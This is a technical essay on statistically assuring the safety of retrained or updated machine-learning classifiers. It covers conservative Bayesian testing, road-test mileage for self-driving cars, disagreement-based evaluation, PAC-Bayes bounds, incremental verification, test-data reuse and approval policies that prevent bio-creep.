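*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, then finds the worst prior that shares them. To predict 46 clean demands under that prior, the tester needs 46,861 clean demands instead of 4,602. With one failure, the total is 52,320 instead of 9,229. Most of the apparent reduction in testing under the original rule came from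 the smooth shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had evidence for.

If the assessor divides the possible pfds into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no amount of failure-free testing afterwards can raise it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result accurately reflects how little the assessor claimed to know. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence for a range of failure rates that are very low but not zero. For the 46-demand requirement, the upper end of that range must be below about 0.0002.

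### Road tests of vehicles that keep changing

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a larger scale, because manufacturers update the software throughout the road tests. Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

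Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor asks why anyone would test with only a hundred. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection is fair if the software stays the same, but with monthly updates each version would drive about 52 million miles before being replaced, less than a fifth of the 275 million miles.

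Zhao and colleagues repeated the RAND calculation with CBI. An assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death. That confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure. If deaths occur during the test, CBI can require more miles than the classical calculation even with the 90% prior. To show a rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical calculation needs about 5 billion miles and CBI needs 79 billion.

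They then suppose that the manufacturer replaces version A with version B after version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. How far version B must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than version A. The last column applies the same formula to the runway classifier, whose old version handled 830 demands without a failure.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean runway demands |
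|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 242 |
| 80% | about 170 million | 2,190 |

If the assessor is 100% confident that the new version is at least as good as the old one, every mile the old version drove counts as a mile by the new one. At 80% confidence, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did. This is because the old version had its own strong argument for safety, the 90% prior, and that argument applies to the new one only if the comparison between them is right.

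A very long record can even increase the testing the new version needs, an effect Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". If the old runway classifier had handled 100,000 demands without a miss and the assessor were 99% confident in the update, the new version would need about 9,400 clean demands, three times as many as in the classical test. So many successes suggest that the old version was far better than the claimed 1 in 10,000. The better it was, the easier it is for the new one to be worse and break the limit.

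An assessor could avoid the paradox by discarding the old record, but Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the results with and without prior knowledge before discarding it. The risk behind the paradox is also real, because a version with an outstanding record is hard to match and retraining may produce an ordinary one.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) develops the same argument further. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) instead uses past safe operation to decide how quickly a manufacturer may expand a fleet.

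### How confident can anyone be in retrained weights?

All of these savings depend on *c*, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which an assessor had estimated it. They suggest ways to do so. Experience shows that fixing a known bug improves a program more often than it makes it worse, so a cautious assessor might use 50%. An engineer who adds a safety check to an unchanged system can claim a higher value, because the check can only catch failures unless it introduces a design fault of its own. Formal analysis of both programs might justify an even higher value.

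Retraining is harder to justify in this way because it fixes no identified fault. The best argument for it is that the manufacturer keeps the same network design and training method but adds data, which usually reduces the average error. The manufacturer can also keep a library of images that earlier versions found difficult and reject any update that gets them wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention such libraries, along with simulator tests before release and formal checks on what the network may learn, as ways to build confidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaces.

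A history of successful updates would be more direct evidence. But if 20 updates out of 20 had been improvements, the 95% lower bound on the share of improvements would be only 86%. Raising that bound to 99% would take 299 updates without a setback, or 25 years of monthly releases, and the manufacturer would have to know that each update had been an improvement. A downward trend in failures doesn't show that every update was an improvement. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of records of how often human drivers took over from the self-driving cars of Waymo, an American developer. They consider such models useful for planning tests but not for judging safety, because the trend contains no information about the latest update.

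The arguments against a high *c* are stronger. If the old classifier misses 1 in 10,000 occupied runways, retraining can at best correct those misses, while nothing in the old record limits how many new ones it can introduce. Training also minimises the average error over all images, and a hundred images of unlit vehicles at dusk hardly affect it. If the update is meant to reduce false alarms, the easiest way is to make the network raise alarms less readily, which increases misses. In that case, *c* could reasonably be below 50%.

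An excellent old record also makes a high *c* less plausible. Suppose retraining is another draw from the same process, so that before any tests both versions have the same distribution of miss rates, with a mean of about 0.001. The chance that the new version is no worse than the old is then 50%. If the old version then handles 3,000 demands without a miss, that is evidence only about the old version, and the chance falls to 20%. (This calculation treats the two rates as independent and uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000, from an example by Littlewood and colleagues.) In practice the two versions share data and design, so a good record is also evidence that the process is good, and the true figure should be higher. Nuclear assessors have used two-stage models to estimate the quality of the process from several systems, but Littlewood and colleagues object that these models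 need another prior, over that quality, which is even harder to justify.

The evidence manufacturers usually have therefore doesn't support a figure of 99% for an ordinary retrained network. The old record can still help them decide whether an update is worth testing and which conditions to test most thoroughly, but they shouldn't use it to shorten the test.

The manufacturer can be nearly certain that an update won't miss more obstructions than the old version if the aircraft runs both networks side by side and warns the crew whenever either one detects an obstruction. The pair can then miss an obstruction only when the old network also misses it, provided that the new network doesn't slow down or disturb the old one. The old record therefore carries over in full as long as conditions stay the same. This works for an update meant to catch more obstructions, but not for one meant to reduce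 false alarms, because every false alarm from the old network still reaches the crew.

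## Can testing be cheaper when the new weights are close to the old ones?

An assessor can learn more about an update by running both versions on the same images than by studying the old version's record. If the two versions rarely give different answers, the new one can't be much worse than the old one. Researchers have tried to reduce testing by comparing the versions' answers, measuring how far the weights have moved, and reusing mathematical proofs about the old network.

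### Labelling only the disagreements

When both versions give the same answer to an image, they are either both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. When a classifier has only two possible answers and the versions disagree, exactly one is right. Running both versions reveals the disagreements, and people then have to label only those cases.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this idea into a tool for developers. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically testing every change a programmer submits. The developer writes a condition on the new version's accuracy, the old version's accuracy, and the share of answers that differ between them, then sets a tolerance and a confidence level. The tool calculates how many test cases are needed. If the confidence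 interval includes the condition's threshold, the result is "unknown", which the developer can treat as a pass or a fail, though for a safety-critical classifier it should be a fail.

Suppose a medical classifier gets 12% of cases wrong, and an update changes at most 2% of its answers. The developer wants to estimate the difference in error rates to within one percentage point (*m* = 0.01) at one-sided 95% confidence (α = 0.05). Each case scores +1 if only the new version is wrong, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the difference in error rates.

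Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, using only the range of the scores, which is 2 here. It requires

*n* = 2² ln(1/α) / (2*m*²) ≈ 59,900 cases.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the scores. The variance can't exceed the share of disagreements, *d* = 0.02, because every other case scores zero. It requires

*n* = (2*d* + 2*m*/3) ln(1/α) / *m*² ≈ 1,400 cases.

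The versions disagree on at most about 28 of these, and only those need labels. The 12% error rate doesn't appear in either formula, but it would matter if the developer tried each version on different patients:

| Test | Cases | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, Hoeffding | 59,900 | 59,900 |
| Different patients for each version, Bernstein | 25,700 | 25,700 |
| Same patients, Bernstein, at most 2% disagreement | 1,400 | 28 |
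| The same, but spending half of the 5% on checking the 2% | 1,720 | 34 |

The last row is the realistic one because the developer has to confirm the 2% limit on a further sample, which can be unlabelled. With so few labels, each one must also be correct, because a single error changes the estimated difference by about 0.14 percentage points in the 1,400-case test.

Renggli and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, a slightly sharper version of Bernstein's, and a much higher confidence level. For versions that disagree on 10% of cases, estimating the difference to within one point at 99.99% confidence takes about 21,900 cases, of which 2,188 need labels. Labelling those at five seconds each takes about three hours. They also applied the tool to eight successive entries in a competition to recognise emotions in text. At a tolerance of two points, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268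 labelled items. The tool needed 4,713, fewer than the 5,509 in the competition's test set.

Some updates can be tested without labels. If the two versions disagree on a smaller fraction of inputs (*d*) than the tolerated loss (*m*), the new one can't be worse by more than *m*, even if it is wrong every time they disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, checks this first. If the check fails, people label a sample of the disagreements, and the number of labels grows roughly as (*d*/*m*)². He proves that no method with the same guarantee can improve on that growth rate, and that a method that ignores the disagreements needs about 1/*d* times as many labels. When he replayed real pairs of models, 56% of the tests on harmless updates ended without any labels.

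Those experiments also show that an update that looks minor can make a classifier less accurate. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits hardly affected accuracy, but halving the rank of the weight matrix, another way of compressing a network, reduced it by a median of 14 percentage points.

The savings depend on having many unlabelled cases that represent service conditions. Balachandran's guarantee also assumes that cases are independent and that the operational profile is stable. Whether a case is labelled must not depend on whether an answer was wrong. If the runway manufacturer labelled only the approaches that crews complained about, the sample would be biased.

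### A difference is not an error rate

To get the new version's error rate from a comparison, the developer has to add the difference to the old version's error rate, which may be out of date. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) encountered this problem at Medtronic, which makes implanted heart monitors. A neural network checks the monitors' alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. After retraining the network to reduce false alarms, they ran both versions on 4,302 recordings. The versions disagreed on 307, so experts had to review only those, 93% fewer than usual.

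Musgrove and colleagues took the old version's specificity, 72.7%, from an earlier study. They estimated a gain of 14.8 points from the disagreements, which put the new version at 87.5%. Experts then labelled every recording in a separate set of 1,372. On this set the new version had a specificity of 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old version had 81.4%, so the gain was only 7.5 points. The 72.7% figure was too low for these patients and the estimated gain was too high, and the two discrepancies nearly cancelled out.

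The results for missed episodes are less reassuring. Estimated sensitivity rose from 98.8% to 99.1% in the comparison but fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on the fully labelled set. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so neither test shows whether the update increased the miss rate.

### Why the runway test does not get cheaper

The runway manufacturer already has the labels, because a team that parks a vehicle on a runway knows the right answer. The expensive part is obtaining the scenes, and a paired comparison needs more of them than a direct test.

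Suppose the manufacturer knows that the old version misses exactly 1 in 2,000 occupied runways. The limit is 1 in 1,000, so the update may add at most 1 in 2,000. In the best case, the two versions agree on every test scene. By the same calculation as for a failure-free test, it then takes 5,990 scenes to show with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 1 in 2,000, twice the 2,995 scenes without a miss that the direct test takes. If the versions disagree on as many as 1 in 1,000 occupied runways, then by Bernstein's inequality it takes about 28,000 scenes to estimate the difference in their miss rates to within 1 in 2,000, although only the 28 or so on which they disagree would need labels.

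The same holds for any limit *p*. If the old miss rate is *p*₀, a comparison that finds no disagreements needs about 3/(*p* − *p*₀) scenes, which is more than the 3/*p* of the direct test unless the old version never misses. If the only evidence about the old version is a failure-free test that bounds its miss rate at 0.001, the allowed disagreement rate is zero.

An update that changes little can be more likely to pass the comparison than the direct test. A version with a miss rate of 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of passing the direct test. If that version merely compresses the old weights and disagrees with the old version on 1 in 100,000 occupied runways, it has a 94% chance of matching the old version on all 5,990 scenes in the comparison. But the manufacturer must already have strong evidence that the old version's miss rate is well below the limit, and a month of service won't provide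 that evidence.

Pairing works well for the medical classifier because it makes many errors and the two versions share most of them. Pairing helps less with the runway classifier, which makes so few errors that its two versions can have only a few in common.

### Better on average, worse on particular cases

A small average difference can hide errors that the old version didn't make. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial breast-screening program on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The new version was significantly better at separating women with cancer from those without.

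| Cancers | Total | Scored 10 by the old version | Scored 10 by the new version | Gained a 10 | Lost a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Diagnosed later, between screenings | 200 | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The second row matters more for patients, because radiologists hadn't found these cancers and the program might have helped. The update brought no overall gain in that row, but it changed the result for 47 women. In the first row, both radiologists had considered 3 of the 11 lost cases at least moderately suspicious.

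*Negative flip impact*, a measure from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), is the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make. If any score below 10 counts as a miss, the new version missed 48 of the cancers that radiologists found, and 11 of those misses (23%) were new.

Other medical updates have had similar side effects. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* describes a study of a program that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. The updated version found eight of ten stents, while the old version found none. But the update also gave lower calcium scores, and 18 of 110 scans moved from the moderate category to minimal. Radiologists preferred the old version's output in 58% of cases.

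Sometimes an update only changes the scale of the scores. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a new version of a tuberculosis detector was better overall but gave higher scores, so a clinic that kept its old threshold would get many more false alarms. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each version as if it were a new product.

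Developers can't find all the new errors by checking only the cases where the old version was unsure. Ricci and colleagues note that negative flips also affect images that the old network classified with high confidence. Even comparing all the old and new answers can miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes images that both versions classify correctly, but that an attacker can change slightly to fool only the new one.

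A common check is to label the disagreements and test whether the new version got significantly more than half of them wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact form of this check, McNemar's test, to detect language models that have deteriorated. It is the wrong test for accepting an update, because failing to find a significant loss doesn't rule one out. Suppose the medical developer labels 28 disagreements and finds 18 new errors and 10 corrections. That imbalance isn't significant at the 5% level, so the update would pass, even though the observed loss is 0.6 percentage points and the true loss could be as much as 1.6 points at the stated confidence.

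*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates an update that must be safe in each of 32 groups of cases but is slightly worse than allowed in one. With 512 cases per group, a rule that rejected updates only when it detected harm released this update in 99.7% of trials. A test with a non-inferiority margin released it in 2.6%.

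Each of the 32 groups can have its own test at the 5% level, without a correction for multiple tests. An update must pass every test to be released, so one that is unsafe in any group has at most a 5% chance of release. However, adding groups makes a safe update more likely to be rejected, because it can fail any of the tests. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there were too few test cases.

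### Bounds that depend on how far the weights move

The simple bound from training images has to hold for every network that training could have chosen, which in the earlier example took 5.5 billion images. *PAC-Bayes* bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, depend instead on how far training moved the weights.

The developer first chooses a probability distribution Q₀ over weights, called the prior. Unlike the priors in Bayesian inference, it doesn't have to express a belief about the classifier. It only has to be independent of the images that go into the bound. A natural choice is the deployed weights *w* plus random noise. Training on new images then produces a second distribution, Q, centred on the updated weights *w′*. Write R̂(Q) for the average share of misses on the *n* new images when the weights come from Q, and R(Q) for the corresponding miss rate in service.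 A standard form of the bound, due to Maurer, holds with probability at least 1 − α for every Q at once:

kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√*n*/α)] / *n*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from Q₀, and kl is the same measure for two error rates. If there are no misses on the *n* images, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − R(Q)). For 100,000 images, a divergence of 50 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is (50 + 9.4)/100,000, so the miss rate is at most about 0.0006. A fresh failure-free test of the same size would give a bound of 0.00003, which is twenty times lower.

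A divergence of 50 also allows very little retraining. If both distributions are normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is ‖*w′* − *w*‖²/(2σ²). In a network with a million weights, a divergence of 50 means the typical weight moves by a hundredth of σ. If it moves by a tenth of σ, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound rises to 4.9%. The developer could reduce the divergence by choosing a larger σ, but noisier weights make the network more likely to misclassify the images. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) observes that the divergence is often the largest part of the bound.

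The result also applies to a randomised classifier, which draws new weights from Q for every image. It doesn't directly bound the miss rate of *w′* or of any other single set of weights. The average miss rate could be 0.0006 even if more than half of the draws had miss rates above the limit of 0.001. An authority that wants to approve one fixed set of weights would need a further argument.

In return, the developer can train the update on the same images that go into the bound. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) does something similar within a single training run. Part of the data determines the prior, all of it trains the final network, and only the part not used for the prior enters the bound. For an update, the deployed weights already provide the prior, so the developer can use every image collected since deployment for both training and the bound.

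The runway manufacturer would need more data for this approach than for a separate test. With a divergence of 50 and no misses, it would need about 59,000 occupied runways to reach the limit of 0.001. Even with no divergence, it would need about 8,200. A manufacturer with 100,000 images could instead reserve 2,995 for a failure-free test and train on the other 97%. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) acknowledges that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from separate test data.

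### Reusing proofs

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly on infinitely many inputs. A typical property is *local robustness*, meaning the network gives the right answer for a particular image and for every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. A *complete verifier* either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. The verifier calculates a rough bound on the network's output. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the verifier splits one unit into its positive and negative cases and calculates a bound for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

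*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves some of this work after an update. IVAN stores the tree of cases from the old proof and starts the new proof from a simplified version of it. It still recalculates the bounds with the new weights, so the new proof is as reliable as one from scratch. In a small illustration, a proof from scratch takes nine calculations and IVAN takes three. Compared with starting from scratch, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The old and new networks must have the same architecture, and the savings depend on their proofs being similar.

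*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proves a property for a whole range of values of each weight, so an updated network needs no new proof if its weights stay within those ranges. Wider ranges allow larger weight changes during retraining, but they also loosen the calculated bounds, which can make the proof fail.

None of these properties is a miss rate in service. To prove a property, the verifier needs a formal description of the inputs and the right answer for all of them. ACAS Xu takes a few numbers such as distance and speed, so engineers can write rules for whole ranges of situations, but nobody can describe every image of an occupied runway in pixels. The runway manufacturer could prove robustness around 10,000 photographs, but the proofs wouldn't show how often the camera will capture a scene unlike all of them. If the photographs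 were random demands, the manufacturer could compute a bound on the miss rate from the share that passed, but that would take as many scenes as an ordinary test.

*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists *differential verification* alongside the statistical tests of Balachandran and of Zhang and colleagues. This method bounds how much two networks' outputs can differ. If it could prove that an update never changes an answer, the old error bound would still hold. That might be possible for a compressed copy of the old network, but not for an update meant to correct mistakes.

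Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, guarantee something closer to an error rate. They calculate a region around the deployed weights in which all weights meet a performance requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on earlier data. If retraining moves the weights outside this region, the developer moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The requirement covers only a finite set of examples, so they add a statistical bound to extend the guarantee to new ones.

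Such a region, combined with a failure-free test, could cover many updates. Suppose the runway manufacturer fixes the region first, then draws 2,995 new occupied runways and proves that every setting in the region classifies all of them correctly. If any setting in the region had a miss rate above 0.001, it would have at most a 5% chance of classifying them all correctly, and a single error would make the proof fail. The manufacturer could therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that every update inside the region meets the limit while operating conditions stay the same. Monthly updates inside the region would then need no new scenes.

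The difficulty is finding a region large enough to be useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, small photographs and text, which are much easier to verify than a runway camera's images. A region in which no setting of the weights misses any of the 2,995 scenes might be too small to contain an update worth installing.

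## What goes wrong when version after version is tested?

Suppose the runway manufacturer puts every monthly version through the full test, requiring 2,995 demands without a failure. An inadequate version then has at most a 5% chance of passing, but that limit applies to a single test, and a long series of valid tests can still go wrong. If the manufacturer submits enough inadequate versions, one will eventually pass by luck, a problem statisticians call *multiplicity*. If the tester reuses the same scenes, earlier results influence the design of later versions, and the scenes stop being a fair sample. If the approval rule tolerates a small loss at each update, the losses can add up, which is called bio-creep.

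### Lucky passes

If 20 versions have a miss rate exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh demands, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Without any dishonesty, a manufacturer who retrains after every failure and submits the result will produce such a series in less than two years.

The 64% is a worst case, because versions further above the limit are less likely to pass:

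| True miss rate of all 20 versions | Chance that one version passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.0012 | 2.7% | 43% |
| 0.002 | 0.25% | 4.9% |

Testing many versions therefore mainly lets through versions that are slightly too bad. However, a version that passes by luck stays in service until another version passes, which can take a long time. If all the later versions are also at the limit, it takes 20 months on average.

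The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% among the planned tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed at most a 0.25% chance of passing an inadequate version, and the chance of any false approval stays below 5%. Each test then takes 5,989 demands, twice as many as before, and a good version with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 55% of the time instead of 74%.

It isn't obvious that an authority should insist on 5% for the whole series. Each landing crew relies on only one version, so the authority may care more about how often a bad version is in service than about whether that ever happens. But someone has to choose a limit for the series, since a limit for each test doesn't imply one.

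### Reusing the test scenes

Staging thousands of new obstructions every month is expensive, so the manufacturer has a strong incentive to reuse the old scenes. Suppose a version misses 30 of 2,995 scenes, an estimated miss rate of about 1%. The engineers add those 30 images to the training data, and the retrained network learns to recognise them but improves little otherwise. It now passes the same test without a miss, although its true miss rate is still about ten times the limit.

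The tester can keep the images secret and report only whether each version passed. That leaks much less information, and the tester can calculate how much protection is needed against the leak. Let *H* be the number of versions the manufacturer will submit, and let α′ be the highest probability that a given inadequate version passes. If the manufacturer never learns the results, the test scenes cannot influence the versions, and the chance that any inadequate version passes is at most *H*α′. If the manufacturer learns each result, the next version may depend on it. There are then two possible second versions and four possible third versions, and the tester has to allow for all 2^*H* − 1 possible versions.

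Renggli and colleagues' testing tool, ease.ml/ci, offers settings based on this reasoning. The table shows these settings applied to a year of runway tests, with a 5% limit on the chance of any false approval.

| What the manufacturer learns | Possible versions | Scenes in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 12 tests are over | 12 | 5,478 |
| Each result, but the tester replaces all the scenes after the first pass | 12 | 5,478 |
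| Each result, with the same scenes all year | 4,095 | 11,308 |

The second setting needs no more scenes than the first because every result before the first pass is a fail, so only one sequence of versions is possible.

Testing twelve versions on one shared set takes 11,308 scenes, while testing each on fresh scenes would take about 65,700 in total for the same overall guarantee. Each extra version adds only about 693 scenes to the shared set. But the tester could never tell the engineers which obstruction their network had missed, which they need to know to fix it. A version with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass only 32% of the time, and a single scene that is difficult for the whole series of networks could block every update.

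Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes publishing a new, rounded score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, and otherwise showing the previous best again. Entrants therefore learn little from small random differences. After *k* submissions on *n* test cases, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of the cube root of ln(*kn*)/*n*. For 12 submissions on 11,308 cases, that is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors, which is acceptable for ranking competition entries but a hundred times the runway limit.

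*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork and colleagues (2015), describes a method for using the same test data to answer many questions. The method computes each answer on both the training data and the test data. The analyst sees only the training result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise sees the test result with random noise added. In one experiment the labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. Analysts who used an ordinary test set to choose the inputs obtained an apparent accuracy of about 63% on it, while the reusable holdout correctly reported about 50%. But for the runway classifier, noise of even one percentage point would hide a miss rate of 0.1%.

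Feng and colleagues also point out that these methods cannot evaluate an update that uses inputs nobody recorded before. If the manufacturer added an infrared camera, the old scenes would contain no infrared images, and the tester would have to stage the scenes again.

In a later paper, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng and other co-authors tried to waste less of the error allowance when reusing test data. A Bonferroni correction reserves some of the allowance for every possible version, even if most updates are good and nearly identical. Their procedures pass the allowance on to later tests when an update succeeds, and account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these procedures approved many more beneficial updates while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

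### What replications of public benchmarks found

Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on the same few public datasets, so the harm from reusing test data should be visible there. To check, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two of these datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

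Reuse doesn't seem to be the main cause. The networks ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old ones, and those that had gained a point on the old images typically gained more than a point on the new ones. If developers had merely adapted their networks to the old test images, the latest networks should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), which covered 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting to reused test data.

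These results are reassuring for developers who compare accuracies to within about a percentage point. They provide much less evidence about a failure-free test, where the result depends on a handful of scenes. Overfitting to three images out of 3,000 would shift measured accuracy by only 0.1 points, too little for these studies to detect, but it could turn a failed runway test into a pass.

### How tolerated losses add up

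Bio-creep can occur even with fresh scenes and a strict error allowance, because each approval can be correct under the rule while the classifier gets slightly worse. Suppose the first runway classifier misses 1 in 10,000 occupied runways, and the rule lets each update miss up to 1 in 10,000 more than its predecessor. If every update adds half the allowed increase, the classifier reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 18 updates, which take a year and a half.

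Feng and colleagues simulated this process for a medical classifier. A developer proposes a new version at regular intervals, and the approval policy tests it on data collected after the proposal. They call an update *acceptable* relative to an earlier version if it is better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than a margin ε worse on either. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version.

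The study compared six policies. *Blind* approves every update, and *Fixed* approves none. *Reset* tests each update against the version currently in use, and *Baseline* tests it against the first version, both at the 5% level. The study introduced the other two policies. *BAC* limits the bad approval count, and *BABR* limits the bad approval and benchmark ratios. Both require an update to be acceptable relative to all the versions approved so far.

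The reason this stops the drift is simple. Write *s* for the sensitivity of a version. Under Reset, a correct approval guarantees only that

*s*(new) ≥ *s*(current) − ε,

so *k* updates can lose up to *k*ε. Under BAC, it guarantees that

*s*(new) ≥ *s*(any earlier approved version) − ε,

including the best of them. However many updates follow, the classifier can never fall more than one margin below its best approved version, as long as every approval is correct.

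BAC uses *gate-keeping*, which runs the comparisons in order from the oldest approved version to the newest and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can then use the full significance level, so adding comparisons doesn't require a stricter test for each. A bad update is unacceptable relative to at least one earlier version. To be approved, it must pass the first comparison it should fail, and the probability of that is at most that comparison's level, however many other comparisons there are.

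### Spending and regaining the error allowance

BAC also has to handle multiplicity, and it does so by giving the developer an error allowance of 0.2, the expected number of bad approvals permitted within a window of 15 time points. Testing a proposal at level α_t uses up α_t of the allowance, and the developer gets that amount back when the test drops out of the window. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, the allowance gives each a level of about 0.013, roughly a quarter of the level Reset uses.

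If the window were infinite, the developer would never regain the allowance it used, and later updates would have almost no chance of approval. A 15-month window avoids this, but the policy then permits an average of one bad approval every 75 months, or about six years, for as long as it runs. An authority might accept that rate for a program that assists radiologists, but is unlikely to accept it for one whose errors can cause a collision.

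BABR lets the developer earn extra allowance. It labels a version as a new *benchmark* if tests show that it is superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. The policy then limits the ratio

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + number of new benchmarks),

so each proven improvement pays for more tests. Counting approvals instead of benchmarks would be easy to exploit. A developer could switch back and forth between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other, and each switch would increase the allowance without improving anything.

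Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, the developer tries to cause bio-creep. Each proposal is worse than the approved version by 0.025 on one measure and better by 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates between proposals. Every proposal looks acceptable relative to the current version, but both measures gradually decline. In the second simulation, the proposals improve for 15 time points and then alternate between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the highest expected number of bad approvals in any window and the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

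| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 |
| BAC | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 |

Reset lost seven points of sensitivity in the first simulation, more than the margin that was supposed to limit the loss. In the second, it did slightly better than BAC. Baseline had the opposite problem. Once the proposals had improved well beyond the first version, an update could be much worse than the version in use and still beat the first one, so the policy kept approving updates during the periods of decline. It approved about 43 versions per run on average, compared with three or four under Reset, BAC and BABR. BAC and BABR avoided both failures. (No bad approvals in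 50 runs is still compatible with a chance of up to 6% per run.)

The protection slows improvement when the developer's proposals are good. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but they reached it at different speeds. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.922 for Blind, 0.840 for Reset, 0.825 for BAC and BABR, and 0.574 for Fixed. Approving every proposal was the best policy for patients in this case, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

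In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Feng and colleagues concede that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. A predetermined change control plan could adopt this arrangement. The guarantees also assume that the population and data source stay constant, and BAC performed poorly in a simulation where the relative quality of the versions kept changing.

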